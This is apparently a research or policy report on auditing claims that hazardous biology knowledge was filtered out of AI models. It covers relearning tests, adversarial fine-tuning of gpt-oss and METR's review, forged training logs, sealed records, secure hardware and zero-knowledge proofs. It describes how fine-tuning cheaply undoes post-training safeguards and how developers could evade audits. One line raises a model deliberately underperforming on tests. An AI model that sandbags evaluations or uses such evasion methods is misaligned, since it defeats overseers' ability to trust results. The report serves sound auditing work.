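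*CertClaim* (2026) describes two ways these comparisons can fail. Some methods test whether the answers follow the same statistical pattern as the claimed model's, and they raise a false alarm when an honest provider changes its settings. Others find the known model that the answers resemble most, and they can accept a model derived from the claimed one. The second error is more worrying for a removal claim. If the developer trained the audited checkpoint further on biology papers and then released it, the product would probably still resemble that checkpoint more than any other model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) likewise describes methods that use only a model's outputs as having limited robustness against realistic substitutions. The auditor should therefore also ask for deployment records, though the developer keeps those.

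What a model can do also depends on the software around it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A product with a web search tool may find such passages, so testing the model alone could understate what the product can do.

An auditor that has the list of checkpoints can run the proxy test on all ten itself, so it depends much less on the test results the developer disclosed. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should keep stable access to the same model even after newer versions replace it, partly so that developers can't report only their best runs. Some results, such as those from a months-long trial with human volunteers, are too expensive to reproduce, so the auditor has to search the developer's records for undisclosed trials.

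The developer's own elicitation also matters less if the auditor can do better, which requires a version of the model without safeguards and enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often get days rather than weeks. Even a well-equipped team learns only about what it manages to elicit. O'Brien and colleagues note that their own attacks give only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. Adversarial fine-tuning for hidden capabilities has the same limitation.

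### "We used no other data"

A single document can disprove the statement "we used no other data". To prove it by sampling, an auditor would have to pick items at random from a list of everything the developer could have used and check that none of them was used in training, but no such list exists.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, gives the example of a developer that could train a model on privately scraped text and then on the trust's data. The developer's records of the second stage would be genuine, so the auditor would have to trace the training back to the untrained model, and would still need some assurance that the starting weights were random. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists verifying that a developer did not use a particular dataset as a problem for future research. Liu and Sharma propose certificates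 for this purpose and have tested them on models of up to 2 billion parameters, but the developer has to produce the record during training.

An auditor can make a large undeclared dataset harder to hide by checking bills, contracts and storage records against the developer's list. But Brundage and colleagues say an audit could detect major undisclosed training runs only at the third of their four levels, and small ones only at the fourth, and that both levels are beyond current practice. At the lower levels, they say, an auditor will probably have to take claims about computing use on trust.

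The claim that nobody is using an unfiltered copy also covers everything the developer has, and it may be harder for careful developers to make than for careless ones. To measure what a filter achieved, a developer needs an unfiltered model for comparison, and O'Brien and colleagues trained one for this reason. So a developer with good evidence that its filter worked probably has a model with the capability it removed from the product. The auditor should ask where that model is, who can use it and what they have used it for. A specific answer, unlike a general denial, gives the auditor something to check, such as access logs.

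### Which gaps matter most

The argument that a model lacks a capability because of its training data needs four assertions to be true together: the corpus shown was complete, the filter worked, the developer trained the model on the filtered text, and no later stage brought the knowledge back. Suppose the auditor is 70% confident that the corpus was complete and 95% confident of each of the others. If these judgements are independent, its confidence in the whole argument is

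$$0.70 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.60.$$

Raising confidence in completeness to 90% would increase the auditor's overall confidence to 77%, whereas raising confidence in the other three judgements to 99% would increase it only to 68%. No matter how the four judgements are related, the auditor cannot be more confident in the argument than in its weakest part. An auditor could easily spend most of its budget on the filter, because a good test exists for it, and hardly become more confident in the conclusion.

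The other tests also depend on completeness, though less obviously. Planted documents pass through the intake that the developer showed the auditor. If some text entered training by another route, perhaps because an engineer added a folder of journal articles to improve the model's chemistry, the filter's miss rate does not apply to that text.

Suppose the fictional developer cooperates fully and every test goes well. None of the 300 planted documents survives, the listed documents leave the expected traces in the checkpoints, and the later stages on the list look clean. The auditor runs the proxy test on all ten checkpoints and finds that the product answers like the model it audited. The auditor can vouch for the ten test results and for the filter on the kinds of text it planted. It also has fairly good evidence that the listed text went into training. But it must take the developer's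 word that 4,000 other documents were not used in training and that no eleventh checkpoint exists.

When a removal claim is based on filtering, the most important thing an auditor must take on trust is that the listed corpus is complete. A small omission is enough to undermine the claim, and no other data test would reveal it. The most dangerous omission is an unlisted late training stage, since late training often uses specialist text. The second most important concern is that an unfiltered copy of the model may exist. Such a copy doesn't affect the product, but it could matter more to the public if staff or thieves can use it. Undisclosed test results and weak elicitation by the developer are less serious, as long as the auditor can run its own tests.

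### Testing the model instead

For a claim about one particular model, much of this effort is unnecessary if the finished model can't do the hazardous task even after outsiders have tried hard to make it. Convincing tests of the final weights would let the auditor set aside all four assertions in the data argument. The auditor still couldn't confirm that filtering caused the result, but most readers of its report care about what the model can do, not how it came to be that way.

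When an auditor relies on tests of the model, the identity of the checkpoint becomes critical. Swapping one checkpoint for another trained on the same clean text would do little harm to the argument based on the data, but a test can't establish anything for certain about a checkpoint that the auditor didn't test. Tests of the product also can't reveal an unfiltered copy elsewhere in the company.

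Evidence about the training data remains useful because no test is conclusive. Choi and colleagues point out that an auditor can aim its tests better if it knows what the model was trained on. Good evidence about the data can also raise the auditor's confidence before testing. In the earlier example, where the test had a likelihood ratio of 4.75, a clean result raised the auditor's confidence in removal from 50% to about 83%. If evidence about the data had already raised it to 80%, the same result would raise it to 95%, provided the two kinds of evidence don't share a weakness. They would if, for example, the developer had built its filter from the same list of topics that the auditor used to write its questions.

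## What can tests on the weights settle without the developer's records?

An auditor that can train the developer's model further can test it for a hazardous capability without knowing what text it was trained on. The fictional developer's 4,000 hazardous documents might have slipped through the filter or come from an unlisted folder. Either way, anything the model learned from them is in its weights. Adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to restore a hazardous capability, can help show whether the capability is there.

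### The cost of relearning

Almost any model can learn a subject if someone trains it on enough text. If an auditor fine-tunes a model on biology papers and its biology score rises, the model may have recovered old knowledge or acquired new knowledge. The amount of training it needed helps to tell these apart. A model that never had the capability has to learn all of it, while a model whose developer merely suppressed it already has most of what it needs. The auditor therefore calculates

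$$r = \frac{\text{training needed to restore the capability in the audited model}}{\text{training needed to teach it to a comparable model that never had it}}.$$

Suppose a comparable model needs 300 million tokens of biology text to reach 45% on the proxy test. If the fictional developer's model reaches 45% after 3 million, *r* is 0.01 and the developer has almost certainly hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. If it needs 280 million, *r* is about 0.93, which supports the claim of removal. A ratio of 0.3 is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned part of the subject from documents the filter missed, or may just learn faster than the comparison model.

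The comparison is essential because a model with nothing to recover can also improve quickly. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes an image classifier trained from scratch without one of the ten kinds of image in a standard collection. The classifier recognised none of those images at first, but typically about 66% of them after one relearning attack. If a classifier reached 66% after its developer had tried to erase that kind of image, an auditor could not conclude from the score alone that the erasure had failed.

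### What the auditor needs

The best form of access is a copy of the weights on the auditor's own computers. Otherwise the auditor can send its training text to the developer, which fine-tunes the model on its own servers and lets the auditor question the result. The auditor has to trust that the developer ran all the training, but can partly check this by mixing in invented facts, such as the geography of an imaginary country. If the model can't repeat them afterwards, the training was too weak or didn't happen. The auditor can also use the invented facts to estimate roughly how fast the model learns something it has never seen, although they are probably easier to learn than virology.

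The auditor also needs its own training text and questions, because a developer that knew them in advance could prepare the model to resist that text. Good material is expensive to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for the WMDP questions and accompanying datasets.

The comparison model is the hardest thing to get. It should have the same size and general training as the audited model, but without the hazardous text. The developer may have one, but the auditor would then have to trust that it lacks the capability. If it had some of the hazardous knowledge, it would learn the rest quickly, and the audited model would appear to retain less of that knowledge than it does. Few auditors could afford to train their own comparison model. According to OpenAI, training its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At $4 per chip-hour,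 that is about $8.4 million. A public model of similar size is cheaper, but it will differ from the audited model in other ways besides the hazardous text.

One version of the test depends less on a comparison model. The auditor fine-tunes the model on text unrelated to the hazardous subject. If the capability comes back, the model can't have learned it from that text, so the capability was probably never removed.

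### Filtering before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues applied both versions to language models whose full history was known. They pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, on the same corpus with different filters. They trained one model on the unfiltered corpus. For the strictest filtering, they dropped every document that their word list flagged. For a milder one, they kept the strict filter in pretraining but used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the later, more specialist stage, which nearly halved the number removed there. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

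They stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Because a model can do well on that test just by picking long answers, they also made two harder versions of it:

- The first has 868 questions and leaves out those that three other models could answer from the options alone.
- The second has 1,076 questions and measures how probable the model finds each answer separately, so that it can't compare the options.

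The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the second version and did no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. On the first version, they still beat guessing. Models treated with circuit breaking, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted text, scored slightly lower than the filtered models there. An auditor who stopped at that point might have concluded that unlearning removed at least as much as filtering.

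Fine-tuning reversed that ranking. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers in up to 10,000 steps, each one adjustment of the weights. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. In earlier studies, fine-tuning had usually undone such added safeguards within a few hundred steps. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text instead, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The Wikipedia result is the clearest evidence in the study that filtering prevented the models from learning the material and that circuit breaking only hid it.

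The result comes from small models that were weaker than other public models of their size and had no training as chatbots. The filtered models could still use a relevant passage if it appeared in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely blocked this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and such a passage together.

The resistance also looks weaker when measured in dollars. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full fine-tuning run in this experiment took about 10 hours on a high-end chip and cost roughly $50. They put the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the original training.

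The small amount of training needed to regain the capability matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to release the weights, but it doesn't show that the removal claim is false. A model that lacks some knowledge may still learn it with little training. An auditor should therefore report both the ratio *r*, which bears on whether the developer removed the capability, and the absolute amount of training, which bears on how long the removal would last once someone tried to undo it.

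### Erasing after training

Later experiments mostly indicate that erasure after training is shallow. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted text. Such a retrained model should ideally recover nothing when fine-tuned on harmless data, but the unlearned language models in the study tended to recover the forgotten content. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tried to recover erased content from a model of about 6 billion parameters by rewording questions, supplying hints in the prompt, compressing the weights and training the model further. Only further training brought the content back, so an auditor who could only send the model questions would not have found that the content was recoverable.

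*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* shows how much the choice of comparison model matters. Its experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text, then used an unlearning method called RMU to erase its medical knowledge. They trained other models on text with either whole medical documents or only the medical passages removed. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did.

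The erased model began with the worst predictions on medical text, so a test before fine-tuning would have made it look the most ignorant. But it caught up fastest. It needed 1.5 times fewer tokens than the model trained without medical documents, and 13 times fewer than the model trained without medical passages. The ratio *r* for the same erased model is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1.5} \approx 0.67 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1}{13} \approx 0.08,$$

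depending on the comparison. The first figure could pass for successful removal, and the second could not.

The second comparison is better because removing whole documents left a lot of medicine behind. Before fine-tuning, the model trained without medical documents predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. The model trained without medical passages did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. An auditor who used the model trained without medical documents as one that "never had" the capability would be comparing one incomplete removal with another.

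A ratio above 1 isn't proof of complete removal either. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned a category with generators retrained without it. Under the same attack, every unlearned generator recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of celebrities. The unlearned digit generators can't have contained less information about the missing category than a generator never trained on it, so they had presumably become harder to train with that attack. An auditor therefore needs to try several kinds of fine-tuning and can't assume that a method that worked on one subject will work on another.

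### Recovery costs in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues provide the best measurements of how much training it takes to restore a capability in models whose training data was actually filtered. They worked with protein language models, which learn to fill in missing pieces of protein sequences. They trained models of five sizes on about 315 billion tokens each, with and without viral proteins, and then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

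The table gives results for the strictest filter, which removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations and costs about $3.30 at the study's assumed prices and chip speeds.

| Parameters | Filling in viral sequences | Approximate cost | Predicting the effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs |
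| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 |

The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. Larger models learned more from each fine-tuning step, but filtering had set them back by more than enough to outweigh this. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. Part of the disagreement may be because the protein models were all trained on the same amount of data, whereas larger language models were trained on more than smaller ones.

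These figures are examples of the ratio's denominator. If the developer of a similar 3-billion-parameter protein model said it had filtered out viral data, but the model matched an unfiltered one after half an exaFLOP of fine-tuning, an auditor would have good reason to doubt the claim. Recovery at 15 exaFLOPs is what the auditor would expect if the developer had filtered the data as claimed.

The comparison has to match both the subject and the size of the model. At 650 million parameters, one group of viral proteins took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs to recover, while others had recovered by the first measurement, at 0.6 exaFLOPs or less. An auditor who tested only one of the quick groups might wrongly accuse a developer of training on it.

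Even training on unrelated material can mislead an auditor. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its predictions for viral mutations improved from 0.14 to 0.21, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. That closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, although it had never seen a viral protein. The model had become better at the task in general. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained. Without an unfiltered model for comparison, an auditor could have mistaken the improvement for the return of a suppressed capability.

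The researchers trained only one model of each kind, and they didn't count the cost of finding and preparing the data. Their largest model is about a fortieth the size of gpt-oss-120b. They think the cost of recovery could become a real obstacle in much larger models, but they can't tell from their data at what size that would happen.

### When the developer attacks its own model

For a large commercial model, the developer may be the only party with the weights, the computers and the staff to run a strong attack. OpenAI ran one on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They took the role of a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost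 never refused. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" level of biological capability, at which a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the others. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from other downloadable models. However, they hadn't fine-tuned those other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

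A model's refusals are weak evidence of what it can do. In one of the tests, which used long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts.

The experiment tested whether an attacker could push the model up to the High level, not whether OpenAI's filter had removed anything. Testing the filter would have required a gpt-oss trained without it, and Wallace and colleagues report no such model. They also didn't try training the model on the documents the filter had rejected, which they list among the ways they may have underestimated its abilities.

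The paper's closest evidence on removal is a comparison with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. After similar training not to refuse requests, the two models did about equally well on biology, so the halving seems to have had little effect. The researchers also suggest a more hopeful reading, that an attacker may gain little by restoring the missing data. But the models differ in other ways, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of the filter for hazardous text.

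### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit; Daniel Kang, an independent expert; and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model. OpenAI didn't ask outsiders to repeat the fine-tuning. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says this was because few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise for such large experiments, so an outside attempt probably wouldn't have revealed the worst case.

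That is a fair reason for OpenAI to run the strongest attack, but a weaker reason for nobody else to run an attack, because O'Brien and colleagues learned a lot from fine-tuning that cost very little, though on a much smaller model. Once OpenAI had published the weights, anyone could fine-tune them without its permission, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model if someone found a problem.

METR says OpenAI kept the scope of the review narrow. Recommendations had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 working days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR didn't assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts of tests. The transcripts and the draft's preliminary results came from a fine-tuned o4-mini, not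 from gpt-oss. OpenAI says the reviewers also had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as highly urgent. OpenAI's count is that it adopted nine of the 17, but METR's own table adds up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
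| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

The difference may come from one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed, since counting it would bring the total to nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out the other five urgent recommendations, several of which improved the experiment. For example, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, the skill in which its models were furthest behind human experts.

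OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to state clearly what would make a model count as High. It replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't tell METR what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. Readers can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they have only OpenAI's word (in audit terms, a representation) that both models were below a threshold fixed before the results came in. OpenAI could have shown METR the thresholds under the nondisclosure agreement METR had already signed.

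The agreement also required METR to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but discloses in a footnote that it removed one passage at the request of OpenAI, which considered the contents of drafts confidential. The passage described differences between the early draft and the published paper, in connection with the missing criteria. Readers would want to know if a developer changed how it explains its threshold after seeing results, but only METR and OpenAI can compare the two versions. The differences may have been unimportant, since authors routinely revise drafts.

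### What a failed attack leaves open

How much an outsider has to take on trust depends on who does the training and who does the testing.

| Arrangement | What the outsider sees directly | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor trains and tests the model | The training and the scores | That these are the deployed weights |
| The developer trains the model and the auditor tests it, like SecureBio with gpt-oss | The scores | Also that the developer trained the model as described and handed over its strongest version |
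| The developer does both and the outsider reviews the method, like METR with gpt-oss | Descriptions and sample transcripts | Also that the reported scores are genuine and complete |

An auditor who has the weights still needs proof that customers use the same ones. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint, not the released weights, and they describe the two as similar in ability. Since the released weights are public, anyone could check that statement if OpenAI also shared the checkpoint.

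In all three arrangements, a weak attack can miss a capability that is still there. The removal claim has failed, whoever ran the test, if fine-tuning quickly restores the capability and a comparable model that never had it learns much more slowly. If fine-tuning doesn't restore it, the auditor has learned only that this attack, with this much effort, was not enough. A developer that attacks its own model also has a reason to settle for a weak attempt, because it hopes the attack will fail.

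An auditor can make a failed attack more informative by running the same attack on a model in which the developer has only suppressed the capability. If the attack can't recover knowledge that is known to be there, its failure on the audited model means little. O'Brien and colleagues in effect made this comparison when their fine-tuning defeated circuit breaking but not filtering. The auditor should also state how much training the attack used, for example by reporting "no recovery after 300 million tokens", so that others can repeat and extend the test. No single attack can establish that the capability is absent.

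The auditor must also assume that the model didn't deliberately perform below its ability, which low scores alone can't rule out.

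## Can sealed or attested records replace the developer's word?

A developer that keeps its own records can change them before an auditor arrives. Cryptography can make changes detectable once a record is sealed, and secure hardware can show which program produced the record. Neither reveals training data that the developer never recorded. Only an unbroken proof of the whole training run could show that the model learned from nothing but the recorded data, and published demonstrations of such proofs cover much smaller models than the ones people worry about.

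### Sealing the corpus

The basic tool is a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, usually 32 bytes long. Changing one letter of the file gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. A developer that gives an outsider a file's fingerprint has made a commitment, which lets it keep the file secret but prevents it from later passing off a different file as the original.

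A single fingerprint of the whole corpus would be awkward, because the auditor would need every document to check it. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check one document at a time. The fictional developer, whose filter rejected 4 million of its 400 million documents, would seal the rest as follows:

1. It numbers the 396 million retained documents and hashes each one together with its number.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves how many there are.
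3. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. That takes 29 rounds, because 2²⁹ is about 537 million.
4. It sends the root and the number of documents to an outsider, who records the date.

The developer does the same for the raw corpus and the log of rejected documents. It also hashes the filter (code, word list and threshold) and each of the ten checkpoints. These commitments total less than 500 bytes, and computing them should take hours at most.

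An outsider needs to hold a copy of the root because a developer that held the only copy could replace a document, rebuild the tree and pass off the new root as the old one. A root lodged the day before the audit shows only that nothing has changed since then, so the developer should lodge the root of the corpus before training starts, and the hash of each checkpoint as soon as it saves the checkpoint.

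### Drawing from a sealed list

The auditor now draws 300,000 numbers between 1 and 396 million, using a random source the developer can't predict. For each number, the developer hands over the document and the 29 neighbouring hashes on its path to the root, which add less than a kilobyte. The auditor recomputes the path. If it ends at the root the outsider holds, the document is the one the developer sealed under that number. If the developer won't produce a document, the auditor counts it as hazardous, just as a financial auditor would count a missing record as an error.

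The auditor no longer has to trust the developer's claim that the sample was random, and it never needs a copy of the whole corpus. With the other commitments, it can rerun the filter on a sample of raw documents, because the developer can't have replaced the filter or the documents since sealing them. It then samples documents from the retained list and asks for each one's counterpart in the raw list.

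Suppose an engineer added 4,000 journal articles after the filter had run. If they are on the retained list, a draw of 300,000 will probably include at least one:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{4{,}000}{396{,}000{,}000}\right)^{300{,}000} \approx 0.95.$$

If the developer left them off the list before sealing it, the probability is zero.

A developer could also pad the list. Adding 400 million harmless documents that it never trained on would halve the share of hazardous ones, and the seal would still be valid. The auditor therefore needs evidence that connects the list to the training run.

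### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's check, which looks for documents that a model predicts unusually well just after training on them, also depends on a commitment. Training starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Choi and colleagues calculate the seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_n) \circ r\big).$$

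Here *H* is the hash function, ∘ joins its inputs end to end, the *d*s are the documents, and *r* is a random number the developer picks so that it can run more than one experiment. Changing a single character in one document changes *s* and reshuffles the whole corpus. An auditor can recompute the order from the hashes and test whether the checkpoints fit it. If the developer makes up a cleaner list of documents after training, that list implies a different order, which the checkpoints won't fit.

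Choi and colleagues also simulated a developer that reports the early checkpoints of one run followed by the late checkpoints of another, to hide what the second run learned at first. The weights changed abruptly where the two runs were joined, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorized the training text reported before that point. Adding artificial checkpoints smoothed the change in weights, but the record still failed the memorization test.

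The experiments used a model of 124 million parameters, trained for the study on about 8.8 billion tokens, and public models of up to 1 billion parameters. The reported 1.3% of extra computation does not include repeating stretches of training. The auditor also needs hardware that can repeat those stretches, and must keep the developer's data, weights and code confidential.

Padding should show up in this test, because the model will not have memorized documents it was never trained on. Small additions are still hard to detect. The smallest that Choi and colleagues tried was 5% extra text, all computer code, in one of 18 stretches between checkpoints. The memory test missed it, but the weights had moved suspiciously far, and repeating the stretch confirmed that something was wrong. With only ten checkpoints, each stretch of the fictional developer's training covers about 40 million documents.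 Even if all 4,000 hazardous documents went into one stretch, they would increase it by 0.01%, 500 times less than in the experiment. The memory effect also seems weaker near the end of training, when developers are most likely to use specialist text.

### The forging argument

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that training logs have a deeper weakness. In each step of training, the program works out how every example in a batch would change the weights and then applies the average. Two different batches can have almost the same average. A developer could therefore take its true log and replace each batch that contains an unwanted document with one that doesn't but has nearly the same average, leaving the checkpoints unchanged. An auditor who repeats one of those steps with the false batch will get nearly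 the recorded result.

Large batches make this easier. If the changes that individual examples call for have a total variance of σ², the average over *b* of them satisfies

$$P(\text{distance from the overall mean} \ge \varepsilon) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

As the batch size *b* grows, nearly every batch has an average close to the same mean, so nearly any batch can replace another. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew random batches from the permitted data and kept the one whose step was closest to the true step. The two steps differed by less than 0.0001, and by about 0.000001 with suitably large batches.

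"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that neither the final weights nor the sequence of checkpoints can prove that a developer didn't train on a given document, because training with or without it could have produced the same weights. An auditor can only verify the training process.

Forging undermines a claim about filtering more than a claim about what the model can do. If clean batches produced exactly the same training steps as hazardous ones, they would teach the model the same things, and a reader worried about the model's abilities would have little reason to care which the developer used. But real forgeries match only approximately. The auditor starts each check from the recorded checkpoint, so small errors don't build up as they would in an actual run on the false batches. The model could therefore have a capability that the text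 in the forged log would not have taught it.

Later work suggests that the known forgeries are fairly easy to catch. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much results differ when someone honestly repeats a training step. They differ slightly because computers round their sums and the order of addition can vary between runs. The errors in forged steps were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who set the tolerance no higher than the honest differences would notice them.

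Suliman and colleagues also discuss an earlier reply by Baluta and colleagues, who would tolerate no error at all. That works if the auditor has the original hardware and software, but auditors often don't. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives mathematical bounds showing that data able to forge a single step is rare, which supports the view that forging is hard. It leaves open whether a developer could introduce an error in one step and repair it in a later one. *zkUnlearner*, a 2025 proposal, includes defences against two known ways of forging.

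Choi and colleagues' seed blocks the attack more directly, because if the developer removes a document from the log, both the seed and the order of everything else change. None of this proves that a better forgery is impossible, and Suliman and colleagues only conjecture that finding valid data for an exact match is computationally infeasible.

### Attested execution on secure hardware

An auditor can ask for proof, produced while the computer runs, of what it did, instead of checking the log afterwards. Some processors have a protected area, or enclave, that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. The processor hashes a program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The program can then sign its inputs and outputs under the same protection. The auditor checks the signatures and compares the program's hash with the one the developer submitted earlier.

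If the fictional developer ran its filter this way, the attestation would link the root of the raw corpus, the hash of the filter and the root of the retained corpus. If it also trained in enclaves, starting from random weights and reading only from the retained corpus, the attestations would show that no other text went into that model. The record would have to cover every later stage, up to the weights that customers use.

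Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 and found that secure mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 10%. That figure may not apply to training a large model, which spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

To rely on attested records, an auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the secrecy of the chip's keys. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. A developer with its own data centre has that access, so an auditor would do better to insist on machines in a building the developer doesn't control.

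A genuine attestation may also cover a program that doesn't do its job. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) mentions a software package meant to restrict an AI system that shipped with most of its rules not loading and no warning that they hadn't. An attestation of the package would not by itself have revealed this. Similarly, a filter whose word list failed to load would pass every document, and the enclave would correctly attest that the filter ran.

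### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof serves a similar purpose without a trusted chip. The developer rewrites a computation as a long series of additions and multiplications, *C*, and proves that it knows a secret input *w* for which

$$C(x, w) = y.$$

In a test of the model, *x* could be the questions and the hash of a checkpoint, *w* the weights, and *y* the score. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, recommend such proofs for on-demand audits, where the developer needs a proof only occasionally and has to keep its model or data confidential.

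In principle, the developer could prove that its classifier scored every retained document below the threshold. The proof would cover all 396 million documents instead of a sample, and the auditor would not have to read any of them. But the proof would still be valid if the classifier missed a kind of hazardous text and gave it low scores.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe ZKAudit, which can produce proofs about training for a recommendation system and an image classifier, MobileNet v2. The classifier has about 3.5 million parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is more than 30,000 times larger. Proofs that a model gave a certain answer are feasible for larger models. The 2024 zkLLM paper reports proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. If each question of a 535-question proxy test needed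 one such pass, proving the score of one checkpoint would take up to 5.6 days, which an auditor could accept. Other systems reduce the computation by proving only a random sample of a model's answers and accepting a statistical guarantee for the rest.

| Method | What it proves | Cost or scale shown | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Nobody has changed the record since the outsider received the root | Cheap at any size | The record was accurate and complete when the developer sealed it |
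| Proof of training data | The checkpoints fit the listed text and its order | Models of up to 1 billion parameters; 1.3% extra computing, plus repeated stretches | The developer made no small additions, and nobody has found a better attack |
| Attested execution | A stated program ran on stated inputs | Less than 10% slowdown for typical queries | The chip's keys are safe, and the program does what it should |
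| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, without revealing the inputs | One pass through a 13-billion-parameter model; training only for much smaller ones | The computation answers the right question about the right inputs |

### A perfect seal on part of the data

Ghanem and Al-Bander's paper, which first appeared in September 2026, proposes a way to grade the independence of audits of AI agents (systems that act with little supervision). One of its scales grades evidence by who could have altered it without anyone noticing.

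| Grade | Kind of evidence | Tampering that an auditor could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account | None |
| 1 | Logs that the company running it controls | Changes by the AI system |
| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle tree whose root an outsider has witnessed | Also changes by the company after sealing |
| 3 | Records from attested hardware or provable computation | Also records that the company invented before sealing |

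The evidence as a whole gets the grade of the weakest record the conclusion depends on. If the fictional developer sealed its corpus and attested its proxy tests, but documented its late training stage only with ordinary logs, the evidence for a conclusion about the finished model would be grade 1.

A record can earn a high grade without covering everything it should. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure and graded its own records on their scale. Certisyn had collected fingerprints of 3,413 public web addresses but had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The fingerprint of such a page is correct, and an outsider can witness it or a secure chip can attest it, but it covers only the beginning of the page.

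The same thing could happen to the fictional developer. If its hashing software stopped at a size limit, the seal would not cover the ends of long documents. If it built the tree before someone added the late training data, the seal would omit a whole stage of training data, and every document the auditor drew would still match the root.

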